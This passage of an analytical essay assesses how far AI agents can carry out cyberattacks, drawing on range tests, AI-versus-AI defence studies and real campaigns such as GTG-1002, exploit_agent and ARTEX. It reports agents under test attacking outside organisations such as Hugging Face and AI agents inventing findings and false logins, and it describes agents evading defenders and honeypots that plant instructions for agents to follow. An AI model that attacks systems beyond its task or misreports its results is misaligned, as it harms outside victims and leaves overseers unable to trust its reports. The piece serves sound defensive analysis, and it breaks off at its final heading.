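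The researchers also built ARTEMIS, a scaffold in which a supervising model assigns work to other agents and a separate module checks each finding before submission. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mix of supervising models with Claude Sonnet 4 running the agents under them. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. Points depended on how severe each flaw was and how hard it was to find and exploit.

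| Participant | Rank of 15 | Findings submitted | Valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $59 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 | 8 | 90.0 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 | – |

(The $60 is the study's general figure for a professional tester.)

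The version of ARTEMIS that came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, cost as much as a person. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh, and nearly half of its findings were false. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings.

The exact ranking doesn't mean much. The better version of ARTEMIS would have come third if ranked by number of valid findings, and the winner had scouted the network before the official start. Each version was run only once, so its rank could have been several places higher or lower by chance.

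The details are more useful, because they show that legacy systems on a real network can favour either AI agents or human professionals. One old server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its control page. The professionals gave up on it, but both versions of ARTEMIS worked from the command line and got in. However, eight of the ten professionals found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page. ARTEMIS handled graphical pages badly, so it reported some minor flaws in the same product and moved on.

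When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its main problem was knowing where to look, as it was for the stronger agents in the Fudan University study half a year later.

This test was still far from a real attack. The university's IT staff knew about it and allowed suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The rules prohibited destructive actions, and participants scored points for individual flaws, so nobody had to complete an operation. The best professionals tended to use one flaw to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. Its models are also more than a year old, so the study is better evidence of what agents can do on a live network than of their limits.

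### Many real networks are weaker than a hardened range

All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them administrator-level access to a system, even though the university scanned for known flaws every month, had strict rules on patching and kept extra monitoring on its more sensitive systems. Zero Energy was a seriously flawed test, but most organisations have never had five months of expert work put into their security.

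Government software has plenty of weaknesses too. In the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, teams from nine UK government organisations spent a month using AI models to examine code they had already published. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, including critical ones that could let an outsider bypass a login or run commands. Some were already known, and other controls blocked some of them. Finding a weakness in code is also much easier than carrying out an attack, but these results suggest that a capable agent would have many places to start.

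A model that fails on a hardened range might still succeed against many real companies. The usual warning about ranges is that they are easier than real networks. That is usually true of The Last Ones, which has a planted attack route and no defenders. Whether it is true of Zero Energy depends on the company being compared.

### Getting in, and the people inside

Most of AISI's ranges skip initial access, which makes them easier than a real attack for someone who starts with no access. This matters less for an attacker who has bought a stolen login, since they start roughly where the agent does. Even the tests on real systems gave the agent some initial access.

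Ranges also usually lack staff, who are one of the best ways into a real network. If an attacker emails all 300 of Calder's employees and each has an independent 1% chance of opening the attachment, the chance that somebody opens it is about 95%. But if each employee also has an independent 1% chance of reporting the email, the security team has the same chance of getting a warning. Staff therefore make a network easier to enter but an intrusion harder to hide, and which effect is larger depends on whether anybody acts on the reports.

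### A five-step path through AISI's own cloud

Most ranges so far imitate a company with its own machines. Many organisations now rent much of their computing from a cloud provider, where permissions often separate one user from another. One wrong setting can expose a great deal, and it may look harmless when checked on its own.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a two-week exercise in which an AI agent attacked a copy of AISI's own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step path that let an ordinary user get into other users' work without those users doing anything. This cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably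 have missed it.

Nobody had planted this path, so the result is stronger evidence than a success on The Last Ones, even though the chain was much shorter. AISI is also a government body that tests hacking agents, so its platform was probably not unusually poorly secured.

AISI ran the same monitoring on the copy as on the real platform, with mixed results. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, with sensors on individual machines, detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected network traffic. The exercise didn't test whether a person would have understood these warnings in time, and they may have been easier to spot because the copy had no real users and so less ordinary activity to obscure them.

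### What happens when defenders respond

After the first Mythos Preview results, AISI said it planned to add endpoint detection (software that monitors individual machines) and real-time incident response to its ranges, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in May 2026 AISI still had no evidence of how models would perform against defended company systems. Zero Energy added protection on individual machines but had no response team.

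Two other studies included defenders who fought back, but these were AI agents. Researchers from Alias Robotics, a security company that makes such agents, ran both studies with a company that sells cyber ranges. This gave the researchers a commercial interest in showing that AI defence works and that ranges need it.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared the same networks with and without defenders, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker. In a network of six machines without a defender, the attacker captured all six targets within an hour. With a defender on one machine it captured four, and with a defender on every machine it captured none. In a network of 30 machines, defending a single machine made almost no difference, but defending all of them cut the number of captured targets from 20 to zero.

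However, the defenders of the larger network won by making every server unreachable. Calder would have to shut down its business to defend itself this way. The defenders on the two more complex ranges also had advantages, including a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and full documentation of the network. A real security team should have the passwords and documentation, but may not know half an hour ahead that an attack is coming.

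One of the defenders, a small model, detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6. It then failed to change the network's passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender, so early detection didn't help without a competent response.

The second study, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), ran Opus 4.6 against AI defenders 20 times. The attacker won all ten runs on a simulated company network and none of the ten on a simulated military one, where firewalls divided it into isolated sections. The researchers conclude that only the network's layout decided who won.

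That is too strong, because the two networks differed in more than layout. The company network also had preset passwords on its firewalls and monitoring tools, and the military network took more work to attack. In the earlier study, an unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take all of the military network, compared with 4 hours for the company network. The attacker in the later study had five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues say more time wouldn't have helped, because the attackers had stopped trying new approaches and were repeating their scans. Starting new attempts might have helped, since most sessions in the earlier study also failed to take the whole network.

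The score probably overstates how much the defenders did to protect the military network. In one run, the attacker made no progress after more than 80,000 password guesses, even though the defender never detected it. On the company network, better defence did reduce the damage. The attacker compromised an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when the small model was.

In 17 of the 20 runs, defenders took between 8 minutes and more than 2 hours to notice the attacker. In the other three they never did, and in one of those the attacker took over the whole company network within 84 minutes. The attackers did little to hide, and none of them disguised its traffic or erased its traces. Defenders mostly noticed them because they scanned the network and guessed passwords. They hid best by using the defenders' own software for managing machines, which they took over in eight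 of the ten company runs. Their limited stealth fits the other evidence, such as GPT-6 Astra's flat scores for evasion and the decoys that agents kept triggering in the Fudan University study.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026) also found that language models struggled to sustain long operations against automated defenders that adapt. But it tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so its results are weak evidence about how GPT-6 Astra would perform.

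### What a proper test would measure

A test with live defenders is partly a race. Roughly speaking, the attack succeeds if

time to reach the goal < time until detection + time to contain the intruder

The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. A security team that noticed such an attack after two hours and needed another three to cut it off would stop it well before it finished, but the 84-minute attack would be over before the team noticed it.

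Existing range results give only the left-hand side. To get the rest, testers would need a human security team working its normal shifts, with the usual load of false alarms and no warning of when the attack will start. They would also need to test the same network without defenders, and preferably with skilled human attackers, since otherwise a failed attack could just mean that the network was hard to attack.

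The testers would also need to record what the agent does once the defenders notice it. An agent that loses one account might abandon the attack, carry on with the same noisy methods, or slow down and hide. Afterwards, the testers would have to check whether the defenders had found every machine the agent compromised.

Two papers propose some of the measures needed. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) proposes measuring which of an agent's actions produce confident alerts in standard security software and which go undetected. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a study of an AI defender on two ranges with industrial equipment, points out that common measures of defence either depend on the inner workings of one type of agent or give only a snapshot after the incident. It proposes a score that can compare AI defenders with rule-based ones. Any such score should count the harm done by the defence, because otherwise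 a defender could score best by disconnecting every machine.

### After the attacker has control

Many ranges end when the agent controls the network, but a real attacker usually has a further goal. Stealing files, as in the Calder story, is one of the simpler ones. An extortionist has to do enough damage that the victim will pay, then negotiate and collect the money. Sabotaging a factory without being caught first may take knowledge of the physical process. These extra stages make a real attack harder, except for an attacker who only wants to sell the access to another criminal and can stop once they control the network.

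### Who can get hold of these abilities?

Some models fall between the unrestricted ones that AISI tests and the versions sold to the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders in August 2026. It is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of requests than usual from accounts that look risky.

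It is hard to say how much safeguards reduce the risk. In Lin and colleagues' study, two existing agents refused the task outright, but ARTEMIS never did, although it used the same underlying models. The safeguards in the study dated from 2025, and developers have strengthened them since.

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor someone who runs a copy privately, and can't withdraw the model. Users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. AISI estimates that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trail the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro barely hindered AISI's tests.

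The estimate of 4 to 7 months covers only two models and doesn't fit one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, very well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat it on The Last Ones despite being seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks must be more than seven months. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them. Both comparisons are with models from before the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI says open-weight developers may or may not repeat that jump on the same schedule.

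Kimi K3 was the first test of that. The British and American institutes evaluated it together in July 2026, before Moonshot AI, its Beijing-based developer, released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot AI has since released the weights.

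Kimi K3's lag depends on the measure. It averaged 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. Measured by the first complete attack, the lag was only about three months, although one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 45%. Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. It ran code of its choice in none of 41 browser-engine tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

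If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. I wouldn't put much weight on those dates, since they are extrapolated from a few models across a jump in ability, but defenders planning for next year should take them seriously.

### Tokens are the cheap part

A 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices when AISI compared them. A skilled person's 20 hours on the same attack would cost $1,200 at $60 an hour. None of the three models has completed the attack in AISI's published results, so these are the costs of failed attempts. The DeepSeek price is also for the company's own service, where it can see what customers do. An attacker who wants privacy has to pay for hardware or find another host.

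For models that do succeed, the rest of the operation probably costs more than the tokens. Suppose that a stolen login, some rented servers and a little human attention cost $2,000, and that each attempt uses $168 in tokens, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The attack works one time in ten. (The $2,000 and the success rate are invented.)

If every failure alerts the defenders and loses the foothold, the attacker has to pay the full $2,168 for each attempt. At a 10% success rate, that averages about $21,700 per success. Free tokens would lower that by only 8%, while doubling the success rate would halve it. If nobody is watching, the attacker can keep trying from the same foothold and pays the $2,000 only once, so a success costs about $3,700. Monitoring therefore makes this attack nearly six times as expensive, even if it doesn't stop any attempt that would have succeeded.

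Checking the agent's work can also take up the time it saves. In AISI's cloud exercise, having a model read the source code was the easiest method to start, but it took the most human time overall because experienced engineers had to sort the real problems from the false ones. A criminal can skip some of that checking by trying each supposed flaw, but this creates more activity that defenders could detect.

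Automation therefore changes the economics most for attacks on large numbers of poorly monitored organisations. The attacker can spread the cost of building a scaffold across all of them, failed attempts cost little, and each victim might be worth too little to justify 20 hours of a skilled person's time without automation. An intelligence service pursuing one well-guarded target can already afford skilled people, so it cares less about cheap tokens than about whether the agent can stay hidden.

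## How much of their operations have real attackers automated?

Attackers have automated most of the work in several real operations, and possibly every step of a few short ones against careless targets. As of late November 2026, nobody had published evidence of AI carrying out a long attack on a well-defended organisation without a person directing it.

Real attacks are harder to interpret than tests. A tester can see every command an agent issues and every hint a person gives. An investigator usually has only part of the picture, such as the victim's logs, a server the attacker forgot to lock, or an AI company's account of what its customer did. (Agents under test have also broken into real organisations that nobody told them to attack, but here the question is what attackers have done on purpose.)

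### GTG-1002

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. In a report that November, it named the group GTG-1002 and described it as Chinese and state-sponsored. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

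The attackers built a framework around Claude, and a human operator gave it targets and general direction. Claude then probed several targets in parallel and scanned them for flaws, according to the SANS Institute's summary of testimony by Anthropic's Logan Graham. Anthropic says the model also exploited flaws, collected logins, moved through networks and sorted stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the removal of data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks*. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work and that people were involved at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

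Only a few of the 30 or so attacks succeeded. Claude also invented findings, sometimes claiming to have logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Somebody therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers questioned whether the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Critics complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, details such as network addresses and file signatures that would let other defenders look for the same intruder. Without them, outsiders could not independently confirm the attacks. Critics also pointed out that the attackers relied on ordinary, publicly available hacking tools, and that Anthropic hadn't explained how it arrived at its 80–90% figure.

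The percentage is hard to reconcile with the reported four to six human decisions. In a campaign of 1,000 actions, for example, a model that did 80–90% of them would leave 100 to 200 to people. If people made only four to six decisions, the model's share would be over 99%. So the percentage probably measures something else, such as estimated effort, or the count of decisions leaves out much of the human work. Either way, the percentage doesn't show how often the operation would have stalled without a person.

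The objection that the attackers used ordinary tools is weaker, because it concerns the attack's novelty rather than how much of it the model ran. Anthropic has since made a similar point. The attackers used about as many techniques as a medium-risk group, but Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100 because of how they had an agent link those techniques together. This doesn't answer the other two objections, but several other companies have since described real attacks with much the same division of labour, which makes Anthropic's basic claim more believable than it was in 2025.

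Anthropic's account suggests that the operator's approvals were partly a precaution and partly a necessary check. A bolder group could drop them if the operator would have approved every theft of data anyway. But if the operator was catching findings the AI had invented, the attack needed a person.

### Google's reports from February to September 2026

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) publishes a regular review of how attackers use AI, based partly on work by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The February edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reports that attackers used models mainly for coding, researching targets and writing deceptive emails, and were starting to take an interest in agents. GTIG had found a tool that advertised autonomous agents but no evidence of anyone using such abilities in real attacks.

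The May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a zero-day exploit that a criminal group planned to use against many victims. The flaw was in a popular open-source system administration tool, and it let anyone with a valid login skip the second login check. GTIG had "high confidence" that AI had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. Its evidence was the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

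In this case, criminals used AI for one stage of the attack, building the exploit. People planned the campaign, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in their implementation probably interfered with the exploit's use. GTIG warned the software's developer before the planned mass attack, so there is no known victim. The exploit is better evidence that criminals can get useful research from a model than that a model can run an attack.

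The other evidence in May concerned a suspected Chinese group that used two open-source agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework kept a lasting record of its findings and used it to choose its next tool, while the other looked for flaws and checked whether they were real. GTIG described the human oversight as minimal but reported no break-in. The agents automated reconnaissance and part of the search for a way in.

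GTIG also examined PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to one of Google's Gemini models and receives instructions on where to tap. The model makes decisions during the attack, but only about how to operate one phone, and it does not set the goal.

The September edition described a much larger success. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an attacker, probably after money, who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a credential theft campaign in under six hours. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* reports that the campaign compromised thousands of logins belonging to other organisations.

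The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and changed the network addresses they used, all without manual intervention. However, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker broke into the first organisation before assembling the framework, and that the scanning and theft followed prepared playbooks. The attack on each organisation was also short. Taking one login from each of a thousand organisations means repeating the same few steps, and a failure at one organisation doesn't affect the next, whereas a failed step in a 32-step attack can block every step after it.

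GTIG said in the same report that it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets and had seen only attempts to build them. One Chinese espionage group used Gemini to design a framework that would observe a target, reason about it and act, but GTIG disabled the group's accounts while the group was still building it.

### What the exposed server proves

Ten weeks later, Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Its analysts had found an unprotected server holding a framework called exploit_agent, which was connected to several AI models. They said attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time".

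The framework watches for security updates to popular web applications. When one appears, it compares the old code with the new to find the flaw the developer fixed, then drafts and launches an exploit for it. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that these flaws are not zero-days, so the attack works only on sites that haven't installed the update.

The server also held stolen data, along with scripts for guessing passwords, exploring internal networks and keeping control of compromised web servers. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, some of the scripts removed rival attackers' footholds. The stolen data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education sites.

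The published evidence doesn't establish that the AI carried out the whole attack, from finding a flaw to stealing the data. Google has not shown that an exploit written by the framework led to any of the thefts, as NDTV notes, and the operator could have obtained the data in another way. Google also hasn't reported that a model ran the later scripts. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* adds that nobody can tell from the published data how many French sites the operator compromised, and cautions that comments in Russian on the server are not reliable evidence of where the operator comes from.

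The success rate is also missing, and it could be low. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of exploits that didn't work appeared online, most of them probably written by AI. A framework that drafts and launches exploits automatically might also produce many that don't work. A comment on the server described exploit_agent as a "pilot", which suggests the operator was still trying it out.

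The server is good evidence that somebody built a system to automate everything from reading an update to attacking a site, and Google says the system ran without a person approving each step. The server is weak evidence that the system worked well, and almost no evidence about any stage after initial access. TechRadar's headline, *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, goes further than the findings support.

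Google was more cautious in its forecast than in its slogan. In the same November report, it expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to emerge in the next three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, which implies that it did not count exploit_agent as one. Google can consistently claim to have seen a fixed flaw found and exploited this way but not a fully autonomous attack, because a whole attack is a longer job.

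### ARTEX

The best evidence about longer operations comes from ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it on GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October because of the abuse and said it was meant only for authorised tests, but copies and a commercial version remain available.

ARTEX is a scaffold with no model of its own. The operator defines the targets in scope, and a model breaks the job into objectives that the system can verify. Planning and working agents then carry out the attack, and a reporting agent tells the operator what they achieved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. At least by design, this is close to the definition of end-to-end automation.

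On 13 November, the FBI warned that various attackers had used ARTEX around the world against government, finance, healthcare, defence and several other sectors. In some cases they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI said the framework lets people with little expertise run complex operations against several targets at once.

Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the tool is particularly effective against neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. It also reports that attackers mostly ran ARTEX on cheap Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, rather than on anything like GPT-6 Astra. The attackers succeeded by finding easier targets than AISI's hardened range, so their success doesn't show that these models could beat it.

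#### ConnectWise and Storm-0940

Microsoft attributes one of the biggest ARTEX campaigns to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. The group compromised application logins connected with ConnectWise Cloud Backup and tried them on the service's customers. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, or about 7% of those targeted, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Some outlets mistakenly reported that the attackers gained access to all of the more than 2,250.

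A 7% success rate is enough for an attacker with so many possible victims. But the attempts weren't independent, because one supplier's compromised logins gave access to all of the environments, so the rate is weak evidence of how ARTEX would perform elsewhere.

Google's investigators studied a campaign that overlaps with Storm-0940's activity. The attackers typically took about four hours from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case, according to the Japanese trade site @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*. Some ARTEX attacks failed, one because the agents lacked the permissions they needed and another because software protecting individual machines blocked their lateral movement.

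Microsoft reported an even faster case, in which an agent went from searching GitHub for secrets (passwords and keys that developers publish by mistake) to taking data from a victim's digital vault in five minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). This may be the closest thing to an end-to-end attack in the public record, because it included reconnaissance, initial access and an objective, and five minutes leaves little time for a person to direct the steps in between. But the chain was very short, as if someone at Calder had published the design server's password and the attacker never needed the sales assistant's laptop. The account also doesn't rule out that a person approved a step, and it doesn't give the number of searches that found nothing.

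#### VAPOR PANDA

CrowdStrike, an American security company, described a campaign in which a human operator remained in control and gave instructions in Mandarin, as iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports. A China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA began using ARTEX on 17 October and targeted more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight, including foreign ministries, chip companies and telecommunications providers.

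CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine of these organisations, where they installed a backdoor and explored the network. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports about 140 breaches. Nine is the safer figure because it counts organisations where CrowdStrike saw the attackers at work after breaking in, but it is only a minimum.

In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. That is 19 times the total GPT-6.2 Astra used in its median run on Zero Energy, although the two counts may treat repeated text differently. At the price AISI found for DeepSeek V4-Pro, those tokens would cost about $17, so the operator's time was probably a tighter limit than the cost of tokens.

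#### The South Korean attacks

A Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code agents to attack three large South Korean banks, Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana. The attacks exposed personal data on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one person in China, not a confirmed state group.

If so, this is a striking result for one person, and closer than any other ARTEX case to the bank attack imagined at the start. But large banks also have neglected systems, the kind ARTEX is best at finding, so the theft doesn't show that the agents beat the defences around the banks' most important systems. It is also unclear from the published accounts how often the attacker intervened.

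South Korean police have also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, iAfrica reports. The group stole about 8.2 million records and used ARTEX for most of the attacks. The case adds to the evidence that ordinary criminals find the tool useful, but it adds less to the evidence about how autonomously the tool operates.

Rohit Nambiar of GTIG described the VAPOR PANDA campaign as a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers and said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. Microsoft's list of ARTEX users suggests wider adoption, because it includes Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that stole call records from American telecommunications companies and intercepted calls. A capable group may try an easily detected tool on minor targets and keep its own people for more important operations. Google expects espionage groups that value stealth to use these frameworks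 selectively, according to TechRadar.

### An agent caught looking for a brain

In the summer of 2026, researchers at Symantec, another security company, recovered the full instructions of an agent built to attack systems by itself. They had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent was searching the internet for AI services it could use without paying, so when it found the decoy, it sent the instructions that the model there was supposed to follow.

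Infosecurity Magazine reports that these instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and came with about 74 tools. They covered scanning, exploiting flaws, stealing logins and databases, installing software to mine cryptocurrency and reinfecting machines that their owners had cleaned. This is one of the broadest designs anyone has recovered from a real attacker, but the decoy did not run the tools, and nobody saw the agent compromise anything. Permission to take 100,000 actions is not evidence that the agent could complete even a short sequence of them.

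Amazon learned more from its own decoys, which captured records from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. One campaign in these records stole access keys for AI services and used them to pay for further searches. IBTimes UK notes that Amazon couldn't verify the successes the agents reported on other people's systems. An agent's own record of success deserves little trust, given that Claude invented findings for GTG-1002.

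### The cases compared

| Case | Stages the AI carried out | What people did | Target's defences | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Most stages, from reconnaissance to data theft | Chose targets, approved key steps, probably checked findings | Unknown | A few of about 30 |
| Zero-day exploit, May | Helped find one flaw and exploit it | Planned the campaign | Popular tool, flaw unknown to its makers | No known victim |
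| Six-hour credential campaign | Scanning, theft of logins, fixing errors | Broke into the first organisation, wrote the instructions | Unknown, probably weak | Thousands of logins, attempts unknown |
| exploit_agent | Finding fixed flaws, writing and launching exploits | Built the system, later role unknown | Sites missing an update | Unknown |
| ARTEX, ConnectWise | Several stages, exact share unknown | Set the scope, later role unknown | Compromised supplier logins | At least 162 of over 2,250 |
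| ARTEX, five-minute theft | Search, access and data theft | Unknown, with little time to intervene | Secrets left in public | One reported, attempts unknown |
| ARTEX, VAPOR PANDA | Parts of break-in and network exploration | Gave instructions and stayed in control | Unknown | At least 9 of over 200 |
| ARTEX, South Korean banks | Several stages, exact share unknown | Probably one person in charge | Large banks, but the systems attacked may have been weak | Data on 67,000 people |
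| Symantec's captured agent | Nearly all, by design | Wrote the instructions | Decoy only | None shown |

No case does well on all four scales. The most automated attacks either had easy targets or have no confirmed result. In the VAPOR PANDA campaign, which has the best evidence of who was in control, a person still gave the orders. The success rates for real attacks count victims per campaign, so they don't measure the same thing as AISI's success rate over ten attempts at one network.

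### Why traces rarely show how much a model did

Investigators often point to speed, which is evidence of automation but not necessarily of an AI model. Storm-0940's attacks on Microsoft 365 accounts produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. In another ARTEX case, an agent performed 27 operations in 23 seconds while examining a victim's cloud permissions. These rates are too fast for a person typing, but ordinary scripts have been able to reach them for decades.

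The style of an attacker's code can suggest that AI wrote it, but doesn't show whether AI ran the attack. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) describes an intruder who went from stealing a login for an Amazon cloud account to running code with high privileges in eight minutes. Investigators inferred that AI had written the script because of its comments, its thorough error handling and how quickly it appeared. They may well be right, but a person could have asked a chatbot for the same script and run the attack by hand. AWS describes an attacker who used AI-assisted scripts to sort settings stolen from firewalls, which saves labour without giving the model any control over the operation.

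Adaptation is better evidence that a model was involved. In one ARTEX intrusion, the logs contained 240 events in which several agents seemed to overwrite each other's work, and the system rebuilt its scripts after each error, according to @IT. An ordinary script would probably have stopped or repeated the same mistake. But the victim's logs record only what reached the victim, so they would look much the same if the operator had typed a suggestion to the agents between two attempts.

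In an earlier experiment, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to detect agents directly by putting weakly protected decoy servers on the internet for about three months. The servers' replies contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a script would ignore. The researchers also measured response times, since a model tends to respond faster than a person but more slowly than a script. *Hunting for AI Hackers* describes combining the two methods to identify agents more reliably.

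The decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and identified 8 possible AI agents, about one in a million. That number is far out of date, and it excludes agents that avoid weak decoys or ignore planted instructions. The method can reveal that a model is choosing the commands, but not whether a person is supervising it, which is what matters here.

Each kind of observer sees only part of an attack. Anthropic could read the instructions that GTG-1002 gave Claude but had a limited view of what happened inside the victims' networks. A victim's security team sees the network but not the instructions. A server that an attacker left unsecured can hold both tools and stolen data without any record linking the tools to the data. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no AI company sees the conversation.

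The public cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because careful attackers with stealthy agents are the least likely to appear in reports. Investigators found exploit_agent because its operator left a server open, and they recovered the other agent's instructions because it entered a decoy system. The UK's NCSC says current frameworks "trade stealth for speed" and warns that later ones may be quieter. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said after the May discovery that for every zero-day his team could trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there". He may be right, but a claim about untraced cases is hard to check.

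Reports may also exaggerate how much attackers have automated. Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Symantec all sell security products, and an attack by autonomous AI makes better publicity than one by a person using a script. Google advertised its own AI defences when it announced the November findings. Victims may also prefer to blame AI rather than admit they missed an update. These biases inflate estimates of automation, while undetected attacks lower them. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a lack of confirmed cases is a poor basis for policy.

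It will probably become harder to tell from the traces whether AI carried out an attack. Google expects fewer clues as agents and their operators improve, according to @IT. Attackers can also remove some clues deliberately. GTIG found an automated influence campaign whose prompts asked the model for "intentional typos" so that its posts would seem human, and attackers could just as easily ask for code without tidy comments.

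To measure the human share of an attack, an investigator would need the operator's timestamped messages to the agent and the victim's logs for the same hours. Comparing them would show whether the operator sent a message just before the agent got past an obstacle or stayed silent throughout. CrowdStrike's account of VAPOR PANDA includes some of this evidence, such as the operator's language and the number of tokens the agents read. Police who seize an attacker's computer might find the rest, so the South Korean arrests could eventually produce better evidence than any report published so far.

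## What do intrusions by AI agents under test show?

These intrusions show that AI agents can break into real organisations without anyone ordering or directing the attack. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents were supposed to be taking a test but instead attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and got deep into its systems. Anthropic and AISI also found that agents they were testing had attacked outsiders.

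Unlike most investigators of criminal attacks, the testers had the agents' instructions, most of their commands and often their written reasoning, so they could check whether a person was directing the agents.

### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

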